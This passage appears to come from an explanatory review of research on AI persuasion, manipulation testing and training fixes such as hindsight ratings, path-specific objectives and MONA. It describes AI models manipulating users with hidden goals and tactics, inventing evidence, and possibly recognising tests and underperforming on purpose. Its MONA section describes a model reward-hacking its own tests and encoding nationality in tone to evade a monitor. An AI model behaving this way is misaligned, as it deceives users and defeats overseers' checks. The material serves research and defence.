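Without the accuracy instruction, the model was about as good at spreading false beliefs as at correcting them. Participants rated the conspiracy-promoting version's arguments as stronger and thought it gave them more new information. In the first experiment, though, corrections more often caused large shifts in belief. Of the people who heard the case against a theory, 16% moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for one.

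The accuracy instruction cut the promotional effect by about two-thirds but barely reduced the correcting effect. In about 15% of conversations, the model did not promote the theory, often because it began presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. When it did promote the theory, it was less convincing than without the instruction.

Some of the effect remained because a model can mislead with true facts by choosing suggestive ones and leaving out context, much as someone can scare a person out of flying by talking about real crashes. Instructing the model to be accurate doesn't prevent this, and a fact-checker who checks each claim separately may find nothing to flag.

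A fourth experiment used newer models and explicitly allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theory by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 usually ignored the instruction to argue for the theory and argued against it, so belief fell by 14 points. Developers can therefore build a capable model that mostly refuses such requests, but other leading developers had not done so at the time of the experiment.

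Conversations that promoted a theory led participants to believe it more, but had little effect on which social media posts they said they would share. Conversations that argued against a theory had a large effect on sharing. The researchers also had a model correct the AI's false claims after each misleading conversation. In the first experiment, this left people less convinced of the theory than they had been at the start, though outside a study someone would have to know that a correction was needed.

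### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

An assistant can also change a decision without lying, flattering anyone or having a harmful aim. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter. *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) tested that assumption with 50 professional analysts.

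The analysts spent about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Their client was a fictional farming cooperative that wanted to know whether to expand or discontinue an advisory service for its members. According to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news report, the board wanted the service to raise productivity by about 3–4%, but it had not defined productivity.

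The analysts had to make four choices on the way to a recommendation, each between two defensible options:

- whether to measure yield per hectare or yield per unit of operating cost
- whether to compare each farm before and after it joined the service, or to compare farms directly and adjust for their differences
- whether to estimate the effect for the farms that had joined or for the whole membership
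- whether to count all farms equally or give more weight to those that produced more.

Each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points. In an invented example, the service raises yield per hectare by 5% and yield per unit of cost by 2%. An analyst who uses the first measure will tell the board that the service works, while one who uses the second will say that it doesn't, and neither will have made a mistake.

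For each analyst and each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. Its hidden instructions also required it to argue honestly, not falsify data, and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts didn't know that the agent had an assigned side.

The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When an analyst had already taken a position, they switched in 60% of cases if the agent disagreed and about 7% if it agreed.

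A fifth coin flip decided whether the agent would favour expanding or discontinuing the service. It changed recommendations by 17 percentage points, which is not statistically significant in so small a study. But the four earlier flips correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The team had not preregistered this exploratory analysis. If the result holds up, the agent largely settled the outcome through technical choices that the board would probably never examine.

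Afterwards, more than half of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. The 15% is weaker evidence than it may seem that analysts were unaware of the agent's influence, because people convinced by an argument normally give the argument as their reason, not the person who made it.

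### Why honest advice can displace judgement

The study measured deference, and Herdağdelen and colleagues don't claim to know whether the analysts were persuaded or merely went along. Either way, accepting the agent's suggestion was not an error, because the agent was competent and gave real reasons, and both options were defensible. But the board was paying for an analyst's judgement, and a coin flip decided most of these choices instead.

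One reason is that the agent usually stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the study, notes that this happened in 77% of the decisions. Many analysts probably had no view yet. In 39% of the decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

People's judgements tend to shift towards the first suggestion they see, which psychologists call anchoring. This affects experts even when no AI is involved. An article in The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with altered prices. The agents' valuations followed the listed prices as closely as the students' did. The students admitted that the prices had influenced them, but most of the agents insisted they had relied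 on the property, the neighbourhood and their professional judgement.

An AI agent supplies a ready-made argument along with the anchor. Checking that argument can show the analyst that it is sound, but won't reveal the equally sound argument for the other option. KIberblick points out that a review looking for errors won't catch the problem, because the choice contains no error. Turner (2026) similarly argues in *AI advice and expert judgment* that an analysis can look sound while depending on choices the analyst barely considered.

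Expertise helps in some studies and not in others, perhaps because experts are good at finding invalid work, which doesn't help when an agent's suggestions are valid. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes 20 professionals who did the same data-science test with an AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions, and experts more often slowed down to check the agent's work. In the coin-flip study, where the agent's suggestions were valid, neither experience nor education reliably reduced its influence, according to another Chinese news report, IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026).

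The agent also seems to have made the analyses faster and less prone to serious flaws. IT之家 reports serious flaws in methods or code in 55% of the analyses done without AI and 6% of those done with it, and median times of 90 and 65 minutes respectively. However, the group without AI had only 11 analysts, so the 55% represents six flawed analyses. 新智元 reports that these analysts had chosen to work without AI, so they may have differed from the others in skill or motivation. The benefit is plausible, but the coin flips are much better evidence of the agent's influence.

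The study has other limits. It used one task with invented data, and the team registered its analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The analysts knew the methods but not farming, and nearly a third had two years or less of professional experience in analysis. Specialists who work on their own subject and answer to colleagues might defend their views more firmly.

The agent was also instructed to take sides, unlike an ordinary assistant. But an agent without such instructions made the same five choices in 91% of test runs, so ordinary users would repeatedly encounter the same preferences rather than random ones. If many teams used the same model, their agreement could look like independent confirmation even though it came from one source. The researchers suggest that agents could make the best case for each option or ask for the user's view first.

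### Do laboratory effects reach the wider world?

Simon, who studies AI's effects on society at Oxford, accepts that models can persuade people but doubts that this will make as much difference as some fear. Researchers pay participants to sit through a conversation, but a campaign has to first get people's attention and then change views they may have held for years.

The cost of reaching people also limits how much money AI can save campaigns. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, with this cost included, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That is a saving of about a quarter to a half, which is enough to matter to a campaign.

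Several researchers who found large effects share these doubts. AISI wrote that there was little evidence of anyone using such systems to persuade people maliciously at scale, and that people might not choose to have long, fact-filled political conversations outside an experiment. In the petition study, Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that a would-be persuader's main obstacle may be getting people to engage at all. The follow-up to the debater study, published after Simon's article, strengthens the sceptical case, since about six-sevenths of the AI's effect on opinions had disappeared within months.

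However, a single conversation still had an effect of 1.9 points many months later, which is more than the human experts achieved. Nobody knows yet whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect. Effects of this size would be hard to detect in the world without a comparison group, so the lack of visible damage is only weak evidence that there is none. In the debater study, Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI for two-way text conversations with voters, but those reports don't cover whether the conversations work.

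The argument about attention is strong for campaigns but weak for assistants, because people bring their questions to them. Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) reports that people delegated consequential tasks in more than half of roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude. An assistant with a hidden aim, or just a consistent preference, would already have these people's attention. The experiments on hidden steering and deference therefore seem more relevant to ordinary use than the contests with debaters, although they are much smaller.

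A more speculative reply concerns future systems that pursue their own aims. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that such systems could influence a decision-maker along with their allies, constituents and social media, and that the decision-maker might be unable to avoid AI even if they tried. Nobody has tested this, and laboratory chats with a stranger provide little evidence for or against it.

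Sceptics can answer that politicians have always relied on technical advisers with their own biases and interests, and democracies have survived. The comparison with AI advisers holds as long as leaders understand enough to judge the advice and can get a second opinion from someone who thinks differently. If leaders consult several AI agents built on the same model, they might get the same opinion from all of them.

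## How are models tested for manipulation?

A developer can test a new model by having it talk to people and measuring what they believe and do afterwards, or by having another AI system search its replies for manipulative tactics. Akbulut and colleagues did both in their study of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. They ran nine experiments, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, personal finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India), with 10,101 participants in total.

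### A chatbot with a hidden goal

Participants gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the subject and then gave their opinion again. In the American finance experiment, for example, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one. Chance decided how they learned more:

- In the explicit-steering group, people talked to Gemini, which had a hidden goal, such as moving their money into the risky fund, and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics.
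- In the non-explicit-steering group, Gemini had a hidden goal but no list of tactics, and its instructions told it not to invent information or deceive anyone.
- In the control group, people turned over cards with short written arguments and talked to no AI.

The cards were one-sided too, so the experiments compare a biased conversation with biased reading matter. Conversations lasted at least five exchanges.

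Participants could then act on their opinions, partly with their own money. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition and donate some of their bonus, which was $3 in the US, to a campaign group. In the finance experiments, they received another $1, which they could keep or stake on the split they had chosen. They believed that a replay of past market data would double the stake, return it or halve it. In the health experiments, they could give up part of the bonus for a trial of a food supplement. Participants learned at the end that the campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious.

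The team scored efficacy differently depending on people's initial views. Someone who started on the opposite side from Gemini counted as changing sides if they crossed the midpoint of the scale. Someone who already leaned toward Gemini's side counted as strengthening their view if they moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80.

| Outcome | Cards | Hidden goal only | Hidden goal and tactics |
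|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Policy: agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: staked the extra bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Akbulut and colleagues report these results as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who didn't. With tactics, 327 people in the finance experiments changed sides and 175 did not, so the odds were 1.87. With cards, the odds were 0.54, which gives an odds ratio of 3.44. The study's largest odds ratio, 4.76, was for strengthening an existing preference for one of the funds.

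Gemini clearly influenced opinions about policy and finance, but it changed what people did with their money by more than chance could explain only in finance. The finance result probably reflects confidence as well as compliance, because people staked the bonus on whatever split they had settled on, and a participant who had ignored Gemini's advice could stake it too.

In health, Gemini given only a hidden goal was no better than the cards at getting people to change sides, and it was worse at strengthening their preferences. Participants found it repetitive and not very knowledgeable. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that its safety training made it stick closely to the information it was given. The cards were also stronger competition in health because they looked like reviews from people who had tried the supplements.

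Results from one country did not carry over well to another. Participants in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In policy and health, participants in India were more willing to commit money or sign up for something, although fewer of them strengthened their views.

People may have changed their minds for good reasons, since a conversation about two funds can cover things that six cards cannot. These percentages are therefore not rates of successful manipulation. The study uses the term "persuasive efficacy" because its measure can't separate manipulation from legitimate persuasion.

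### Counting the tactics

To measure propensity, the team looked for eight tactics: appealing to guilt, appealing to fear, turning people against an out-group, making them doubt their sources of information, making them doubt their own perception, making false promises, pressuring them to conform, and creating false urgency or scarcity. A language model judged every reply from the policy experiments. It flagged at least one tactic in 30.3% of Gemini's replies when Gemini was instructed to use them and in 8.8% when Gemini had only a hidden goal.

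Gemini's replies were more than three times as likely to contain manipulative tactics when it was instructed to use them, but the policy results in the two groups were too close to tell apart. This is the main evidence that how often a model uses such tactics (propensity) doesn't reliably predict how much it influences people (efficacy). The instructions did affect some opinions about finance and health, but the team did not count tactics in those conversations and had not validated its judge on them.

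The team also checked individual tactics. People were less likely to change their opinion in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change it where Gemini cast doubt on their sources or attacked an out-group. No tactic was reliably linked to what people did afterwards. These correlations are hard to interpret, because Gemini may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting. The comparison between the groups is better evidence because people were randomly assigned to them.

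A low count of manipulative tactics therefore doesn't show that a model has little influence, but the count is still useful as a measure of process harm.

The count is also rough. On clear examples that outside experts had labelled, the judge was right 95% of the time. On a harder set of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, its accuracy against two human labellers was only 57%. Experts agreed with the judge more than they agreed with the laypeople, but their agreement with the judge was only 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Part of the difficulty is that a warning counts as an appeal to fear only if it exaggerates a danger, so to classify a warning about cuts to health insurance, the judge has to know what the cuts would do.

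The study leaves out two things that matter for unintended manipulation. First, its eight tactics don't include flattery or plain false reports, so the hotel assistant's claim to have made a booking would fit none of them well. Second, no participant talked to a version of Gemini that had no hidden goal. The team tested that only in simulated conversations, where a second model played the participant and Gemini's task was to help it reach a decision. The judge found a tactic in 1.9% of Gemini's replies, which is the study's most relevant figure for everyday use.

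In the same simulations, the rate was 22.3% with a hidden goal and 64.5% with tactics as well. Both rates were more than double those with real people. Akbulut and colleagues think simulated participants probably behave differently from real ones.

### Tests without people

Recruiting, paying and debriefing 10,000 people is slow and expensive. A benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with a scoring method, avoids this. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests models for dark patterns, a web designers' term for tricks such as a hidden opt-out. The researchers wrote example prompts by hand and had language models write more, for a total of 660. Fourteen models answered each prompt once, and three of those models then judged all 9,240 replies.

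DarkBench has six categories:

- brand bias, or favouring the developer's own products
- user retention, or encouraging a false sense of friendship
- sycophancy
- anthropomorphization, or presenting the chatbot as a person
- sneaking, or changing the meaning of a text that the user wanted summarised or rephrased
- harmful generation, or producing dangerous or misleading content on request.

On average, the judges found the dark pattern in 48% of replies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rate, 30%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B had the highest, 61%. Sneaking was the most common pattern, at 79%, and sycophancy was the least common, at 13%.

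All 14 models are now old, and the prompts were meant to provoke bad behaviour, so the 48% average is weak evidence about ordinary use. Comparisons between categories are also unreliable, because the prompts in some categories may be more provocative than those in others. Harmful generation doesn't really belong among the categories, since a user who asks for misinformation and gets it has not been manipulated, but leaving it out would lower the average only to about 47%. The judges may also have favoured their own model families, as Gemini rated its family's brand bias more leniently than the other two judges did.

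Kran and colleagues conclude that some models are "explicitly designed" to favour their developers' products. The models' replies alone can't establish that, since the bias could also come from the training text.

The larger limitation of DarkBench is that it has no human participants, so it can't measure how replies affect people. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, showed 34 people pairs of replies, one with a dark pattern and one without, in 11 scenarios. People readily noticed fake authority, prying questions and commercial bias. They often missed flattery, politeness and long-windedness, which they took for normal chatbot behaviour. Some noticed a dark pattern and liked the reply anyway because it was comforting or convenient. The sample is far too small to give reliable rates, but the results suggest that replies with the same DarkBench score could affect people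 very differently.

Benchmarks can include longer conversations by simulating the user. In *CogManip* (2026), which tests 13 models, GPT-4o plays the user and also judges the conversation. A tactic that GPT-4o fails to recognise could therefore be missed by both the simulated user and the judge.

A program can replace the judge if the test has a factual answer. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, had models sell products, some with known defects, to a scripted buyer who asked five factual questions. A program compared the answers with the product's specification. The other five tasks included bargaining, debating and sorting someone's email. Six models were tested, with 13,590 runs in total.

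A model's rank on one task barely predicted its rank on another. Across the first five tasks, the average correlation between rankings was 0.055, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The most manipulative model in the debates was also the least manipulative when selling. With only six models, the rankings are noisy, so some of the tasks may be more closely related than this suggests. Still, it would be unwise to call a model honest because it did well on one task.

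The main influence on how often models manipulated also differed by task. In bargaining, it was the penalty for lying. In a game about contributing to a common fund, it was the instructions, which ranged from forbidding manipulation to permitting it. In sales, product quality mattered over three times as much as the instructions. A tester who tried many instructions but only good products would have had little chance of seeing a dishonest seller.

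### What the results are for

Test results can affect whether a company releases a model. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework*, a set of rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Version 3.1 of the framework (Google, 2026), dated 17 April, defines a critical capability level for manipulation, which a model reaches if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, to the point where one could reasonably expect additional harm on a severe scale. Google labels the level exploratory and says it may change substantially.

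Google tests a new frontier model before its first external release. It analyzes the model more closely if the model reaches an alert threshold, which is set below the critical level. Once a model reaches the critical level, Google may release it only after an internal body has reviewed a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google's framework also recommends stronger protection of the model's weights against theft.

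The definition sets no numerical threshold, so an outsider can't tell whether an odds ratio of 3.44 is close to it. Reviewers may also consider whether competitors' models are equally capable and less well protected, in which case another release adds little risk. That is reasonable for one company deciding alone, but if all of them reason this way, each can use the others' models to justify releasing its own.

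Google treats manipulation as a form of misuse, meaning someone using a model to do large-scale harm. It therefore matters whether a model will help, as well as how skilled it is. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked models to argue for causes such as radicalisation. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost always refused, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request.

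This scheme is a poor fit for an assistant that has learned to flatter because users reward flattery, since nobody is misusing it. According to Google's framework report on Gemini 3 Pro, the framework focuses on harmful outcomes, so frequent manipulative tactics would not be enough to reach the threshold. Later versions of a model need a new assessment only if their capabilities have grown in ways that could undermine the case for releasing them. An update like the one that made GPT-4o flatter users changes a model's manner more than its abilities, so it might not require a new assessment. Google's other safety practices could catch the problem, but this threshold probably wouldn't.

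OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion in April 2025 from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, the counterpart to Google's. It reserved the list for severe new harms that it could measure and that would be sudden or irreversible. It said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

Handling persuasion through rules for behaviour instead of a capability threshold has some merit. Persuasion usually does its damage slowly, and Google's framework cites this, along with society's ability to defend itself, as a reason not to require more costly security. Rules for behaviour can also cover flattery, which a capability threshold misses. But OpenAI dropped its commitment to measure how persuasive its models are and to hold back any that are too persuasive. It partly restored that commitment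 within weeks, when it promised after the GPT-4o episode that deception could block a release.

In the EU, some manipulation is illegal regardless of a company's framework. Article 5 of the AI Act bans manipulative techniques, subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, but only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models also defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. The false hotel booking would probably be legal under Article 5, because a night without a room is only a nuisance for most people. Article 5 would much more plausibly cover a chatbot that talked a gambling addict into stealing. Akbulut and colleagues measured smaller harms partly because these could add up to a large one if they happen to enough people.

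### Why a pass can mislead

Both the law and Google's threshold depend on serious harm, which an experiment cannot ethically cause. The team could tempt people to risk a dollar but not their savings, and could offer them an imaginary sleeping tablet but not talk them out of taking a real medicine. Anyone applying the results has to extrapolate from small stakes to large ones, and could overestimate or underestimate the risk. People may guard their savings more carefully than a dollar they have just been given, but someone desperate for money may be easier to manipulate than a paid volunteer.

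The experiments also left out the settings that look most dangerous in chat logs. Akbulut and colleagues list mental health, companionship and romance as subjects for future work, along with techniques tailored to vulnerable people. A few exchanges can't reveal a dependence that takes weeks to develop. An average over thousands of participants would also reveal little about a model that behaves badly with one user in fifty. The assistants trained by Williams and colleagues did this while passing standard tests.

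A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. A model that suspects a manipulation test could lower its propensity score by avoiding appeals to guilt and false urgency. It could also lower its efficacy score by deliberately arguing badly, and so stay below a threshold it would otherwise cross.

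Real participants may make a test harder for a model to recognize, since they write less predictably than a simulated user. But Gemini's instructions in these experiments described a covert goal and a choice between two funds that don't exist, which might be enough to reveal that it was a test. In other safety tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both wrote that they might be in a test, and a model could also recognize one without mentioning it.

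Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has about 15 pages on harmful manipulation, including a section on independent external testing. Its chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks has a separate section on whether the model recognised tests or deliberately underperformed. The manipulation chapter has no such section, although a model that can tell when it is being tested could deliberately underperform on manipulation tests too.

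A model is least likely to mistake conversations with actual users for a test. Anthropic's researchers found disempowerment potential in such conversations by having Claude rate them, and developers could look for manipulative tactics in the same way. But they can do this only after release, when the users the test is meant to protect are already talking to the model.

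## Can the training objective be changed so that manipulation earns nothing?

Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data leaves the incentive to mislead users in place. Developers could change the reward instead. In the booking example, which uses invented figures, an honest assistant averages 0.78 thumbs-ups per booking, while one that lies about every failure averages 0.90 if nobody checks before rating. A better reward would score the honest assistant higher even when users don't notice the lie at the time.

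### Rating after the trip

The simplest change is to ask for the rating later. Suppose travellers rate the assistant after the weekend, and those who arrived to find no room never give a thumbs-up. Successful bookings still earn 0.9 and honestly reported failures 0.3. An assistant that lies about failed bookings now averages 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.72, less than the 0.78 it would average by reporting them honestly.

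The real consequences of an assistant's advice take time to appear, and it would be wrong to let people be harmed by bad advice in order to train a model. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) therefore simulates the consequences. After the assistant gives its advice, another language model plays the user and makes a decision. A world model, which can be the same language model, then predicts what happens next, and an evaluator rates the advice based on that outcome.

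The foresight value and the hindsight value are two estimates of the user's utility, U = Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ; θ), where sₜ is the state of the world at time t, aₜ is the user's action, θ is the user's preferences, and γ < 1 gives later rewards less weight. The foresight value is the utility expected under the user's beliefs about the world after the conversation. The hindsight value is the utility expected under the world model's predictions. An assistant can raise the foresight value by making the user too optimistic, but this doesn't raise the hindsight value if developers keep the conversation out of the world model's input. The world model may still make mistakes, but the assistant can't exploit them by lying to the user.

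Liang and colleagues also prove that longer hindsight brings ratings closer to full utility. If the evaluator sees N steps of the outcome, the unseen steps can change a comparison between two outcomes by at most γᴺ⁺¹(r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this bound is 9 with no hindsight and about 0.05 after 50 steps. The proof assumes the user's preferences are fixed.

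Their main experiment used a shopping chatbot that could see the features of three products when the customer couldn't. A customer's utility was 0 if they bought nothing, −1 if they bought a product without the required feature, and up to 1 if they bought a suitable product, depending on whether a cheaper suitable one was available. When the researchers trained Llama-2-7B on ratings given straight after the chat, its average rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but customers' average utility was −0.71. Training on hindsight ratings instead gave a lower average rating, 0.41, but a higher utility, 0.18. Utility was still positive, at 0.12, when the small Llama-2 model simulated the outcomes itself.

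In one example, a customer needed a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three televisions had it. The model trained on immediate ratings said two of them did, while the model trained with hindsight said none did.

The team also tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people.

| Result with real people | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
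| Rating after learning whether the product was suitable | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (buyers returning the product) | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally until they learned what they had bought, so immediate ratings would have given the developer no warning.

The hindsight training covered only shopping, but it also improved the model's scores on tests for made-up facts. It had less effect on a test of sycophancy, which measures how far answers shift to suit a user's preferences. The sycophancy score, where lower is better, fell from 0.685 to 0.667.

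This is good evidence that hindsight can stop a model from lying about facts that will soon come to light. But the shop had a complete table of product features, so the simulator could easily check whether a purchase was suitable. A booking system's error log could serve the same purpose. Nobody has such a table for advice about a marriage, so a simulator would have to guess how the advice turned out. The researchers also told participants what they needed, such as 8K resolution, and the chatbots gave prepared answers, so no chatbot had a chance to persuade anyone that they didn't need 8K.

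### Talking the traveller out of the trip

Suppose that when a booking fails, our assistant questions the plan, as the one Williams and colleagues trained sometimes did. It persuades travellers that the trip would have been expensive and tiring, so they stay at home. After the weekend, 60% of them give a thumbs-up. With this steering, the average thumbs-up rate is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84, which is higher than the rate for honesty.

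Collecting the ratings later doesn't help here, because the travellers no longer want what they wanted on Monday, so their later ratings are sincere. If the score is instead based on their original wish to travel, a weekend at home might score only 0.1, and steering would then average 0.74.

| What the assistant does when a booking fails | Rated after the weekend | Scored by the original wish |
|---|---|---|
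| Tells the truth | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Claims success | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Talks the traveller out of going | 0.84 | 0.74 |

The difficulty is that someone has to estimate the 0.1 rating, because the people who could have given it have changed their minds.

### Holding the person fixed

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a general way to remove the reward for manipulation. Designers mark part of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, as "delicate", meaning that it is easy to manipulate and hard to say what state it should be in. Training then gives no credit for any reward that an action gains by changing the delicate part.

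To score an action a, the designers choose a default action ā and work out what the delicate state Z would have been after ā. They then calculate the reward a would have brought if Z had taken that value, so training maximises U(a, Z_ā) instead of U(a, Z_a). In the hotel case, a is talking the traveller out of the trip, ā is only reporting the failure, and Z is the wish to travel. After a plain report the traveller would still want to go, so the weekend at home scores 0.1.

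Designers can estimate the default in three ways. The most principled is to simulate how the person would have developed under a policy the designers trust. They can also forecast how similar people usually change, or assume the person will stay as they are now.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push them into a river. Ordinary training teaches it to push. If the designers mark the person's position as delicate and fix it at "on the path", the short path earns nothing in the calculation, so the agent goes the long way round. But if the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path. It doesn't help them out of the river, because nothing in its reward depends on their welfare.

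In a more relevant test, the researchers used Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service and marked readers' interests as delicate. This slowed the change in readers' interests without noticeably reducing the accuracy of recommendations. Interests still drifted because the simulated readers came to like whatever they saw, so even random recommendations caused some drift.

Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a reader who already finds radicalising articles the most interesting. A recommender could serve these articles purely because of that interest, and the reader would still become radicalised. Similarly, an assistant with no incentive to make its user dependent could flatter a user who already enjoys flattery, and the user might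 still become dependent.

The method also requires a lot of knowledge. Experiments alone can't determine the scores for effects beyond one step, so designers need a simulator or further assumptions about how people change. They also have to decide what to mark as delicate. If they mark only the traveller's wishes, the assistant can still earn a good immediate rating by lying about the booking, because the lie changes the traveller's beliefs. If they mark beliefs too, the assistant gets no credit for useful information that changes someone's mind, such as a storm warning.

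### Penalising predicted changes

A less strict approach lets a system change people but penalizes it for doing so. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) first train a model on people's past choices to predict how their preferences would develop under a recommender that nobody has deployed yet. They then compare the prediction with "safe shifts", which are changes the designers are willing to trust.

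They use two such comparisons. In one, preferences stay as they were at the start. In the other, they develop as they would if the person saw random recommendations, which stands in for life without a recommender. The system earns

r(uₜ) + ν₁ r(u₀) + ν₂ r(uₜ_random),

where r is how much the person values the chosen item, judged by their present preferences uₜ, their initial preferences u₀ and the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. The numbers ν₁ and ν₂ set the weight of the two comparisons.

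In the hotel case, suppose the traveller would still have wanted to go if left alone. With equal weights, talking the traveller out of the trip after a failed booking earns 0.6 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.8, and honesty earns 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.9. With only one of the comparisons, manipulation would win by 0.7 to 0.6, because the penalty would reduce its reward too little to make honesty the better choice.

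Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users whose choices were more predictable under certain preferences, so a recommender could gain by pushing users toward those preferences.

| What the recommender was trained for | Value by present preferences | By initial preferences | By "random" preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present preferences only | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
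| All three | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The higher total isn't surprising, since the second recommender was trained to increase it. The −0.08 is more interesting because the first recommender kept users highly engaged with recommendations that were worth nothing by their original standards. The second recommender avoided this, but its engagement was about 30% lower, which would matter to a company that sells advertising.

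These figures come from training with direct access to the simulated users. When the researchers used their learned model of users instead, the penalty still worked, raising the total from 3.36 to 15.52. However, the learned model estimated the unpenalised recommender's total at 7.17, more than twice the true figure. It ranked the two systems correctly, but its error was larger for the one that manipulated people.

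The method relies on an assumption about how preferences produce choices, which is hard to check with real people because nobody can observe their preferences directly. It is also deliberately overcautious. It penalises any change that isn't on the designers' list, so it would penalise a music service for introducing someone to jazz, even if they ended up loving it.

### Withholding later rewards

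Manipulation can also take several steps, and the early ones earn no reward by themselves. Suppose an assistant tells a traveller that confirmation emails often arrive late, so there is no point looking for one. Ten messages later, it lies that a failed booking went through, and the traveller doesn't check and gives it a thumbs-up. If training covers the whole conversation, that thumbs-up reinforces the remark about emails as well as the lie.

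*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", breaks this connection. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours actions that maximise the current reward plus expected later rewards, rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ and so on. MONA counts only the current step, rᴵ + rᴬ, where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's approval, based on how useful they think the action is likely to be later. The overseer gives this approval without waiting to see what happens, so the later thumbs-up no longer reinforces the remark about emails. The overseer doesn't have to recognise the trick, as long as they see no particular merit in the remark.

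The researchers tested MONA on Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one task, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote a program to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very easy tests, followed by poor programs that passed them. With the same rewards, MONA produced programs that scored lower on the model's own tests but higher on independent ones. The set-up was somewhat artificial because the researchers had told the model it was a bad programmer in order to leave room for improvement.

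In another task, the model summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the summary. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right answer, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary. It described one Welsh applicant's finances favourably, but when the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", the summary became much more doubtful. With MONA, nationality had no effect on decisions.

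The researchers think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training, so the monitor may not have taught it to hide this. In one run they accidentally reversed the penalty, so that the monitor rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary model still hid it.

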